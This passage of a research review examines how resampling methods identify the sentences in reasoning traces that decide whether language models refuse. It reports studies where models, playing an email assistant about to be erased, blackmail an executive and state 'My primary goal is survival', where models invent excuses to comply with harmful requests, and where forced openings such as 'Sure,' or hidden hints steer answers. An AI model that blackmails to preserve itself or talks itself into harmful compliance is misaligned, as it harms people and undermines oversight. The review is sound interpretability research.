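An average of abrupt changes can look gradual. Suppose the standard deviation in each of 32 traces stays at 0.5 until one decisive sentence and is zero from then on. If the decisive sentences are spread evenly along the traces, the average falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0, just as it would if every trace declined steadily.

The spread between prompts can distinguish these cases. If the changes were abrupt, half the traces would be at 0.5 and half at 0 midway through, giving a standard deviation of 0.25. If the declines were steady, all the traces would be near 0.25, with little spread. The paper shades the spread around each curve but does not use it for this comparison. It argues against the averaging explanation on the grounds that individual traces also changed gradually. This is some evidence, but it comes from three prompts, and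 with only ten rollouts per point, a sudden change can look uneven.

Relative position also hides how long the traces are. In one example from the paper, GPT-OSS-20B refused a request about harming animals after a trace of four sentences, which restated the request, called it disallowed, cited a policy and stated the decision to refuse. The first sentence is a quarter of that trace, but would be only 2% of a trace with 50 sentences. Two models could therefore both settle whether to refuse in their first sentence and still have very different curves. GPT-OSS-20B may well write longer traces for borderline prompts, but the paper does not report their lengths. Plotting the results by sentence number would remove the problem.

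Each model also had its own set of borderline prompts. The three listed for R1-Distill-Llama-8B ask for help with identity theft, a false news story meant to cause panic, and a false story about a politician. The three for GPT-OSS-20B are much milder. They ask what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, for a description of someone using a discriminatory term, and for a social media post against surrogacy. Requests like these give a model more to weigh, so the prompts rather than the model could explain the slower decline. Sampling temperature may also matter, since the researchers used 0.6 for every model and the published default for GPT-OSS-20B is 1.0.

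Ri and colleagues found that refusal was mostly settled after the first fifth of a trace, and GPT-OSS-20B was one of their four models. Their finding is compatible with a gradual decline because they averaged over prompts that they had not selected for being borderline. If a tenth of those prompts were still completely undecided at that point and the rest were settled, their measure of disagreement would be only about 0.09.

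Their other experiments provide better evidence on the contrast. They counted how often a trace switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, and compared 100 final answers from before each switch with 100 from after it. They also tested a defense that makes the model begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first." The last two columns show how the defense changed the rates of complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

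| Model | Switches per trace | Share of switches with a significant effect | Harmful prompts: compliance without → with the opening | Harmless prompts: refusal without → with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 8% | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 13% | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 21% | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 28% | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

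GPT-OSS-20B switched least often, but its switches were the most likely to change the outcome. Across the models, 87% to 98% of the switches that had a significant effect shifted the outcome in the direction the text implied.

The forced opening also moved GPT-OSS-20B the least, by about four percentage points on either kind of prompt. This is consistent with a decision that does not depend on the first sentence. But GPT-OSS-20B often begins by checking a request against its policies, so the effect may also be small because a reminder about safety adds little. An opening that pushed the model toward compliance would be a more demanding test.

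Phi-4-Reasoning has 14 billion parameters, roughly midway between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and its developers trained it to reason by supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. The forced opening still raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points. This result makes size a somewhat less likely explanation, though one model is not enough to separate the effects of size and training.

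Ri and colleagues also compared answers with and without a reasoning trace. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where the trace changed the outcome, it usually moved GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal and the other three models toward compliance.

### Imitation as an explanation

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason for the contrast. A student model learns to imitate finished traces, while a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from rewards which ways of reasoning work. The student's reasoning might then have "the form of deliberation without its full function". If so, research on refusal in distilled models may not apply to models trained in other ways. This matters because many safety researchers work with distilled models, which have public weights and are small enough to run with little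 compute.

The explanation has to fit the paper's other suggestion, that the students inherited their sensitivity to openings from their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, including rewards for safety. If its refusals also depend on the opening sentence, then reinforcement learning does not prevent this dependence, and distillation did not create it.

Both suggestions could be true. Across many different prompts, DeepSeek-R1 may tend to start with "the user is asking" when a request is one it will refuse. A student that learns from the text alone could pick up this association and apply it to a single prompt where either opening is possible. The opening would then cause refusals in the student, while in the teacher it would only reflect the kind of request. Forcing the 28 openings on DeepSeek-R1 would test this idea. Distillation would be a good explanation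 if DeepSeek-R1's refusals hardly changed, but not if they changed as much as the students' did.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on imitation is evidence against the idea that imitating another model's reasoning makes deliberation matter less to the outcome. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with several published safety methods. Two methods that used traces from other models made the outcome harder to predict from the activations at the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11, and largely preserved the number of switches that affected the outcome. Two methods that used each model's own traces reduced that number. However, the first two methods used only 1,000 to 2,000 safety examples, compared with the 800,000 samples used to train the R1 distilled models. They also raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to about 71%.

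The comparison between distilled and safety-trained models is also very small, because the paper reports sentence-by-sentence curves for only one model of each kind. Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a different teacher, would have been an informative third case. The researchers list the small number of models, the ten rollouts per prefix and the reliance on a single judge among the study's limitations.

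### Two forms of "Okay"

Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat or refuse, are also sensitive to how their replies open. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, fixed the first few tokens of its reply, and drew eight rollouts per prompt.

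| Fixed opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |
| "Okay" after a period and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

"Sure" and "I'm sorry" have the effects their meanings suggest. The two forms of "Okay" differ only in what comes before the word, but one has more than twice the refusal rate of the other. The judge in this study read the whole reply, including the reasoning and the fixed opening, which probably inflates the figures for "I'm sorry" because that phrase is itself the start of a refusal. This does not as easily explain the difference between the two forms of "Okay", since the fixed word is the same in both.

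The example replies suggest a link to the distilled models' openings. After the blank line, the model continued "Okay, the user is asking" for both a harmless and a harmful prompt, and then considered how to respond. After the space, it continued "Okay, I'm trying to" for the harmless prompt and "Okay, so you want to" for the harmful one. The spacing seems to have determined whether the model described the request or started working on it, much as the first sentence did in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Two prompts are too few to show how often this happens.

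Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces used in a late stage of Olmo's training. The researchers compared the model's activations with its activations on samples of its training text. Right after the "Okay" that follows a blank line, all of the closest matches came from reasoning traces, compared with only a quarter after the other form.

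That comparison shows a correlation, but the researchers established a causal link for mathematics by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the late-stage data and retraining the model. When they forced its solutions to begin with "Chicken" after a blank line, it solved 37.2% of benchmark problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They did not run a similar experiment on refusal.

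The effect of "Okay" also depends on the model. In two Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a blank line lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts instead of raising it, while "Sure" and "I'm sorry" worked as they did in Olmo. Learned associations explain this more easily than the word's meaning does. Openings that have the same effect in the two related R1 distilled models may therefore have the opposite effect in other models.

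These results make it more plausible that, as Yamaguchi and colleagues propose, a model can inherit the effect of an opening from text it was trained on. But they weaken another part of that account by showing that reinforcement learning can also work through openings. When Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the two models' token probabilities differed mainly at the first two positions of the reply, so a model trained with rewards can depend heavily on how its reply begins.

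In the mathematical tests, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. If refusal works the same way, a sentence could matter more early in the trace than later, because less text has accumulated to counteract it.

### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have resampled refusals sentence by sentence in a proprietary model, or in any model larger than GPT-OSS-20B. All four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues used date from 2025. The method requires the full trace and the ability to restart the model partway through it, so outside researchers need open weights or a company's cooperation.

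Two studies come close to showing where in the trace refusal is settled. Macar and colleagues resampled four larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 100 rollouts per sentence. But they studied blackmail, and started from 20 traces per model that had all ended in it. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the model altered chains of thought and also changed its activations directly. Supplying a different trace can show that the text affects refusal, but not which sentence in the model's own trace settled the outcome.

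## Sentences whose content returns, and influence spread over many sentences

After a sentence is deleted from a trace, the model may write the same thing a few lines later. Suppose a model recalls a rule against fraud and then refuses a request. A researcher cuts the trace just before the rule and samples new rollouts. Many of them open with a different sentence, state the rule three sentences later and still refuse. Counterfactual importance is based on only the first new sentence, so these count as rollouts without the rule. The rule then looks unimportant, even if the refusals depend on it.

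### Resilience and a stricter score

Macar and colleagues measure how persistently a sentence's content returns, which they call its resilience. They compute it in a loop:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and have the model write the rest again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target, anywhere in the continuation.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the content has returned. Cut the trace just before that sentence and have the model continue from there.
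4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sentence passes the threshold, or until a set maximum number of rounds.

Resilience is the number of resamples it takes until the content does not return. The paper's pseudocode gives a value one lower because it counts only the rounds in which the content returned. If the content returned in a fixed share *r* of continuations, the average resilience would be 1/(1 − *r*), so an average of 4 would mean that the content returned in three quarters of continuations.

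The threshold is the median similarity, which is lenient when every sentence in a continuation is checked against it. If each later sentence had a 5% chance of passing for unrelated reasons, at least one of 30 sentences would pass 79% of the time. Resilience may therefore be higher for generic sentences, and for early ones that have more text after them.

The paper also defines a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where the content never appears. If $R_{i-1}^{\text{never}}$ is the distribution of outcomes in those rollouts and $R_i$ is the distribution with sentence *i* kept, then

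$$\text{counterfactual++ importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R_{i-1}^{\text{never}} \,\|\, R_i)$$

In the fraud example, with invented numbers, 10 of 100 rollouts comply when the rule is kept. Another 100 rollouts start just before the rule.

| What happens in the rollout | Rollouts | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| The rule comes first again | 20 | 2 |
| Another sentence comes first, and the rule returns later | 50 | 5 |
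| The rule never appears | 30 | 27 |

Ordinary counterfactual importance combines the last two rows, where compliance is 32 of 80, or 40%, compared with 10% when the rule is kept. The KL divergence is 0.31. The stricter score uses only the last row, where compliance is 90%, so the divergence rises to 1.76.

Discarding the other rollouts can mislead, because whether the rule appears later depends on what the model writes in between. The 30 remaining traces may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may have written early in them that the request was for a fraud-awareness course, which made it both more likely to help and less likely to mention the rule.

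In an extreme case, the rule has no effect, and half the rollouts comply whether the model keeps the rule or replaces it, but the model cites the rule whenever it has already chosen to refuse. Only the compliant rollouts then lack the rule, so the stricter score compares 100% compliance with 50% and wrongly attributes the difference to the sentence. The filter also favors short continuations, because they have fewer chances to repeat the rule. If a model's refusals are shorter than its compliant traces, this lowers the measured compliance.

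Repairing the traces avoids much of this error. When the rule returns in a rollout, the researcher cuts the rollout at that point, resamples from there and keeps the result, as in the resilience loop, instead of discarding the rollout. In the extreme case, the repaired traces would still end in refusal because the choice came before the rule, so measured compliance would be 50%, which is correct. Macar and colleagues use their resilience analysis to find rollouts for the stricter score, which may limit the problem. However, their formula requires only that the content is absent, so it allows either discarding or repairing rollouts.

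### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment. The model plays an email assistant at a company and learns from the messages that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. For each of four open models, the researchers drew 100 rollouts per sentence from 20 blackmail traces. Another language model labeled each sentence by its function.

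Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four resamples. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that formed a plan. Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every category.

The low score is more convincing because the labeler put plans that emphasized survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised that category's score. The researchers also inserted self-preservation statements at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate barely changed. That test discards no rollouts, so selection cannot explain its result.

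The size of the score is harder to interpret. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a difference of two to four percentage points. But two samples of 100 rollouts from the same distribution would show a divergence of about 0.01 on average by chance. Scores below that level could arise if nearly all rollouts from these points ended the same way, which would leave little for any sentence to change, or if the researchers pooled rollouts before comparing them.

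A sentence can also be unimportant because its content is already in the prompt. In this scenario, the model was instructed to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves those instructions in place. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about whether models act to preserve themselves.

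Refusals often contain similar statements, such as that a request could hurt someone or that safety comes first. The blackmail result suggests that some of these may be easy to remove without changing the outcome, while a plainer sentence that plans the reply matters more. No published study appears to have tested this for refusal, and the result may differ between models. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to recall safety rules, so it might check its policy again after almost every cut. Such a check would be highly resilient, and few rollouts would lack it. Its jump would be near zero because it is so predictable. Repairing traces until the check is gone would show whether the refusal depends on it.

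### Sentences the model would write itself

In many experiments on reasoning, researchers insert a sentence into the model's trace that they wrote or copied from elsewhere. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point. To make an on-policy replacement, they sample many candidates from the model at the same point in the trace and keep those with the intended meaning.

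The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Each inserted sentence expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, proposed an alternative, paused, or questioned the approach. The researchers inserted them at the five most important positions in each trace, and random positions gave similar results. Off-policy sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by close to zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, reducing the rate by up to 100%.

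The researchers also classified how the model responded right after each inserted sentence. In the cases not shown in this table, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
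| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as on-policy ones but had little effect on the outcome, so the model must often have returned to its original plan later. In mathematics, by contrast, on-policy sentences were the most likely to have no local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The advantage of on-policy sentences may therefore not extend to every kind of task, and the study did not include refusal.

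The handwritten and on-policy sentences also differ in more than how natural they are. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to the particular idea before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" does not. On-policy sentences may work better because they are more relevant. In another test, an AI agent composed sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than on-policy ones, so high probability alone was evidently not enough.

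An on-policy sentence can still be rare. If a model blackmails in 80% of rollouts from some point, the averaging rule limits sentences that fully prevent blackmail to at most 20% of what it would write next. The intervention then shows the effect of an uncommon choice, but gives little evidence of how often that choice affects ordinary runs.

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of off-policy sentences to error correction, in which the model disregards or overwrites text that is out of character or irrelevant. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can notice such edits by altering half of the traces given to four large open models and asking the models which ones had changed. Accuracy was usually only modestly above chance when the prompt warned of possible changes,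 and at chance when it didn't. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

Explicit recognition that a sentence is foreign is therefore an unlikely explanation, and irrelevance is a more plausible one. When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step into a trace, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark, but their accuracy was in the low single digits for a paraphrased or deleted step. A model might also respond differently to unusual text even if it can't report that anything is wrong.

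This distinction matters for the tests of opening sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested openings in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had written them for the same prompts, so they were on-policy. The same openings were borrowed when tested in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the outcomes were broadly similar. The Qwen model may often write such openings itself, since both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Computing the probability it assigns to each opening would test this.

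Position could also matter, because earlier reasoning may weaken the effect of a sentence inserted midway but not that of an opening sentence. This may be why handwritten safety openings sharply reduced unsafe replies in the distilled models. Earlier reasoning cannot explain why such an opening had only a small effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which leaves two explanations. Refusal in that model may not depend on how the trace begins, or an opening that the model would not have generated may have little influence on it.

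### Influence that accumulates

A search for decisive sentences can find none because the outcome depends on many small steps. Macar and colleagues found evidence of this when they gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

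The researchers then cut each trace after every sentence, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and drew 100 rollouts. The hint could now influence the rollouts only through the transplanted text. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

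Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. An earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, describes it as hidden information biasing a series of choices while the trace still sounds plausible. The model might recall one fact instead of another, or skip a check, without writing an obvious falsehood.

The rise does not by itself show that the hint biased each step, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. As an earlier section explained, traces chosen by their outcome drift toward it even without bias. These traces should be compared with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those showed the same rise, the hint might only make such traces more common rather than bias each step.

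An independent replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, ran a related control. It transplanted the published traces into two smaller models, along with unhinted traces that had reached the correct answer. The published data repeated some questions, so only 38 were distinct. The table compares how often the models gave each trace's answer before and after the transplant.

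| Model receiving the trace | Hinted trace, wrong answer | Unhinted trace, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.30 → 0.93 | 0.33 → 0.91 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.30 → 0.77 | 0.36 → 0.84 |

The smaller models followed correct reasoning about as readily as hinted reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes did not follow a trace, but mostly when the trace contradicted the answer it already tended to give. The experiment shows that reasoning text can transfer an answer from one model to another, with or without a hidden hint.

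The shape of the curves is better evidence for gradual influence than the fact that they rise. A trace that ends at a chosen answer must move toward it, but it could do so in one large jump, and the plotted examples mostly climb in smaller steps. These examples are multiple-choice questions, where evidence for and against each option can accumulate. A refusal may not work the same way.

The timing also depends on what misleads the model. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used the same transplant method with the same model. They added either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare statement that a wrong answer was correct. For each type of addition, they selected 20 traces that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the addition. They cut the traces at every fourth sentence and drew 30 rollouts per cut.

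The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through the trace for fabricated claims and at 72% for bare statements. Linzmayer and Elhadad also took traces that resisted the misleading text and moved them onto a prompt that contained it. The probability of the wrong answer then fell to 0.5 at 29% of the trace for fabricated claims and at 55% for bare statements. They caution that, without a comparison to ordinary traces, the late rise may partly reflect when the model usually commits to an answer.

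Gradual influence would be very hard to find by scoring sentences one at a time. If the compliance probability fell from 0.6 to zero in 20 equal steps, each jump would be −0.03. With 100 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of a jump near the middle of the range is about 0.07. A ranking of the 20 sentences would mostly reflect noise, and the top-ranked sentence could easily be mistaken for the one that decided the refusal.

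Transplanting could be adapted to refusal, though none of these studies did so. Researchers could have a model reason about a borderline request with safety rules in its prompt, move parts of the trace onto the same request without the rules, and measure the compliance probability. Traces that refused without the rules in the prompt would provide the missing comparison.

### Pooling similar sentences across traces

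Small effects become measurable when many traces contain similar sentences. Macar and colleagues used this to study Qwen3-8B's interview decisions. They took eight résumés for which the model's answer varied and gave each résumé four names, each suggesting a different combination of gender and ethnicity. For every pair of résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and drew only one rollout from each sentence.

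They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. A cluster's effect is the average change in the probability of "yes" across all its sentences. One rollout from before a sentence and one from after it give almost no information about that sentence's effect, but averaging over a large cluster reduces the error. *Thought Anchors* instead used many rollouts from a few traces. *Global CoT Analysis* describes most earlier work of this kind as studying a single trace and its resamples.

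Most effects were only a few percentage points. The most consistent came from reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant. This cluster was among the five most favorable for all eight résumés and raised the chance of "yes" by 1.2 to 7.5 points. It may have lowered the model's standard, since an interview is a smaller commitment than a job. For one résumé, noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered the chance of "yes" by 5.9 points.

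Many of the smaller effects may be noise. When both answers are equally likely, a cluster with 2,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The neutral sentence "The candidate is John Smith" had effects from −2.6 to +1.5 points on different résumés. Remarks about overqualification did not always favor rejection. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points for one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the most favorable clusters for four others, at +1.0 to +1.3 points. Agreement across résumés is therefore more informative than any single value.

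The study also linked these effects to bias. Clusters that favored an interview tended to be more common in traces about applicants with names typical of Black women than in traces about those with names typical of White men. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, but it matched the direction of the model's known bias. A separate statistical analysis without resampling attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions to the kinds of sentences that appeared. A name could thus affect the decision through many ordinary remarks, without the trace mentioning gender or ethnicity.

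The same approach could measure whether sentences that mention a rule, a possible harmless purpose or a hypothetical victim tend to change the compliance probability. One rollout per sentence in 2,000 traces of 30 sentences each takes 60,000 rollouts, the same number as 100 rollouts per sentence in 20 such traces. Pooling gives better estimates of small effects that recur, but it can't explain any particular refusal.

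Pooling also has the same weakness as the meaning filter. If a cluster contains near-paraphrases with opposite effects, its average effect could be near zero. Researchers who pool refusals should therefore check how much the effects vary within each cluster.

### Labels and effects

Labeling sentences takes far less compute than resampling, but a label describes what a sentence expresses and doesn't measure its effect on the answer. In the résumé traces, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its measured effect was tiny because earlier sentences had already settled the answer.

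In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find "safety-aware" sentences, in which the reasoning model recognizes a harmful request and therefore refuses, stops or redirects. The labels agreed with human judgments 95% of the time. They counted a trace as safe if it contained at least one such sentence or if a second model judged the whole trace safe. They then checked whether each trace's safety matched that of its final answer.

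On one set of harmful prompts, the two disagreed in 23.6% of cases for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model and none for GPT-OSS-20B. Disagreement shows that the labeled text was not enough to determine the answer. Perfect agreement is harder to interpret, because it would occur whether safety-aware sentences caused the refusals or only stated them.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied sentences that favor compliance rather than refusal. After training on mathematics or code, many reasoning models answered harmful requests that their base models had refused. Their traces often included an excuse the user had never given, such as that the user might be a security professional or a student. GPT-5 labeled these sentences, and its labels matched human annotations with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.7%. Such sentences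 appeared in 20% to 60% of the traces that led to unsafe answers, depending on the model.

These figures measure how often the sentences and unsafe answers occur together. The excuses do not always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach added safety examples to one model's training, about 37% of its safe responses still had such a sentence in the trace. The sentence may raise the chance of compliance, or a model already likely to comply may write it more often.

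Yong and Bach partly separated these possibilities. For 102 labeled sentences, they created on-policy replacements by having the model rewrite each sentence from the same prefix until it no longer contained an excuse. They compared two scores computed from the model's activations, one for compliance and one for the request's perceived harmfulness. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements changed each score by 0.2 or less.

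This is good evidence that the sentences changed the model's internal state, but the experiment did not measure how often each version ended in refusal. The model might have written a similar excuse a few sentences later, or complied without one. Drawing 100 rollouts from each of the two versions of all 102 sentences would take 20,400 rollouts, fewer than *Thought Anchors* needed for two average mathematical traces.

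## How stable the scores are across samples, prompts and models

The claim that a sentence decided a refusal can mean four things. The narrowest is that the sentence would score high again if researchers drew new rollouts from the same trace. The broader meanings are that a similar sentence has the same effect in another trace for the same prompt, on other prompts, or in other models. Each needs its own test, and researchers have studied only the first in depth, mostly on questions with known answers.

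### Sampling error

If the true compliance probability at a prefix is *c*, an estimate from *k* rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/k}$. A jump is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large when both probabilities are near 0.5. The table gives the values for a 50-sentence trace whose compliance probability stays near 0.5, where sampling error is greatest.

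| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of the compliance probability | Standard error of a jump | Jump needed to keep the risk of any false alarm near 5% | Noise added to the sum of squared jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 15 rollouts for each opening sentence. At that sample size, the scores of 0.60 and 0.77 for two openings of the misinformation trace differ by only about one standard error, so the two may be equally likely to lead to compliance. Both scores differ from those of the openings that scored 0.00 by far too much to be chance.

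The usual standard error formula also understates uncertainty when all rollouts agree. If none of ten rollouts comply, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a true compliance probability of 0.26 would still produce that result one time in 20. With 100 rollouts, the corresponding compliance probability is 0.03.

The last column of the table matters for the question of whether a few sentences carry most of the variance. Noise makes every squared jump too large on average. If $\hat{J}_t$ is the measured jump at sentence *t* and $J_t$ is the true one, then

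$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}_t^2] = J_t^2 + \frac{c_{t-1}(1-c_{t-1})}{k} + \frac{c_t(1-c_t)}{k}$$

At a probability of 0.5 with ten rollouts, the two noise terms add 0.05 per sentence, or 2.5 over 50 sentences. The expected value of the true sum cannot exceed the variance of the outcome, which is at most 0.25. Noise would therefore add at least ten times as much to the measured sum as the model's behavior does. Even with 100 rollouts, noise could add 0.25, the largest possible expected value of the true sum. Traces that settle early have less noise, because prefixes with a probability near 0 or 1 add almost none.

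Researchers can correct for this by subtracting $\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})/(k-1)$ from the squared jump for each of the two estimates in it. They can also split the rollouts into two halves, compute the jump in each, and multiply the results. Because the errors in the halves are independent, the product equals the true squared jump on average. With ten rollouts per prefix, both methods are still too noisy for a single trace, since the corrected sum would have a standard error of about 0.6. At 100 rollouts the error is about 0.06, and averaging over many traces reduces it further.

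Noise also produces a recognizable pattern in the curve, because each estimate in the middle of a trace affects two jumps, one into the prefix and one out of it. If an estimate is too high by chance, the curve rises and then falls by the same amount at the next sentence. A change that persists over several sentences is much less likely to be noise.

### False alarms and the top-ranked sentence

Suppose the compliance probability stays at 0.5 throughout a 50-sentence trace. With ten rollouts per prefix, the measured curve would still contain about six jumps of 0.4 or more, including two of 0.5 or more. Testing each sentence at the usual 5% level would flag two or three sentences by chance. The fourth column of the table uses a stricter level of 0.1% per sentence, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the trace to about 5%. With ten rollouts, only a nearly complete reversal would meet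 that stricter level.

Noise has a larger effect when we pick the largest jump. In the flat trace, the largest of the 50 measured jumps would average about 0.55 at ten rollouts and 0.18 at 100. Suppose instead that one sentence lowers the compliance probability from 0.65 to 0.35 and the others have no effect. At ten rollouts, its measured drop averages 0.3, while the largest chance jump elsewhere is usually about 0.5, so that sentence will often not rank first, though it usually will at 100 rollouts.

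Even when the right sentence ranks first, its score tends to be too high, because sentences reach the top partly through luck. To correct for this, researchers draw fresh rollouts from just before and just after the chosen sentence and calculate the reported score from those alone. Pooling them with the original rollouts would bring back some of the inflation. Ko and colleagues followed this procedure when they tested cliff tokens.

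Another way to avoid the problem is to choose the points without looking at any rollouts. Ri and colleagues did this by using the text alone to find switches between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. They tested many switches, so some of their significant results could still be false alarms. But about half of all false alarms would point in the wrong direction, and only 2% to 13% of the significant switches did, depending on the model. So at most about a quarter of the significant switches in any model could be false alarms.

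### A threshold that adjusts to the noise

Ko and colleagues built the sampling error into their definition of a cliff token. With *N* rollouts per position and estimated success probabilities $\hat{p}_{t-1}$ and $\hat{p}_t$, a token counts as a cliff if

$$\hat{p}_{t-1} - \hat{p}_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{t-1}(1-\hat{p}_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{N}}$$

The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at 95% confidence, and the base of 0.1 excludes drops that are real but small. The smallest drop that can qualify is 0.18 to 0.24 with 64 rollouts and 0.35 to 0.43 with ten. Estimates from ten rollouts move in steps of 0.1, so a drop must be at least 0.4 to qualify, and at least 0.5 from most starting levels.

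In the five-sentence harassment example from the beginning, which uses ten rollouts per prefix, the sentence that restates a rule lowers compliance from 0.8 to 0.2. This drop of 0.6 qualifies because the threshold for that pair of values is 0.39. The sentence that states the decision to decline lowers compliance from 0.3 to 0, just short of its threshold of 0.34. With 64 rollouts and the same estimates, the threshold would be 0.19 and both sentences would qualify. For refusal, researchers would also need to apply the threshold to rises in compliance.

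The base of 0.1 makes the test stricter than its 95% confidence level implies. On a curve that stays flat at 0.5, the test would flag about 0.3% of tokens at 64 rollouts and 2% at ten. But the formula adjusts only for the uncertainty at each token, not for the number of tokens tested, so a flat response of 300 tokens would still contain about one false cliff at 64 rollouts and six at ten.

The count also depends heavily on the base. Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs with a base of 0.1, 202 with 0.2, 120 with 0.3 and 80 with 0.4. They kept 0.1 because the higher values missed many tokens that clearly led to failure. But we would also expect the steep fall from 709 to 202 if many of the smaller cliffs were noise. The three Llama models kept 34% to 42% of their cliffs at a base of 0.2, compared with 13% to 30% for the Qwen3 and Gemma models. The Llama models also had the largest gaps when Ko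 and colleagues drew fresh rollouts on grade-school problems, so two checks suggest their cliffs are more reliable.

### What large samples show

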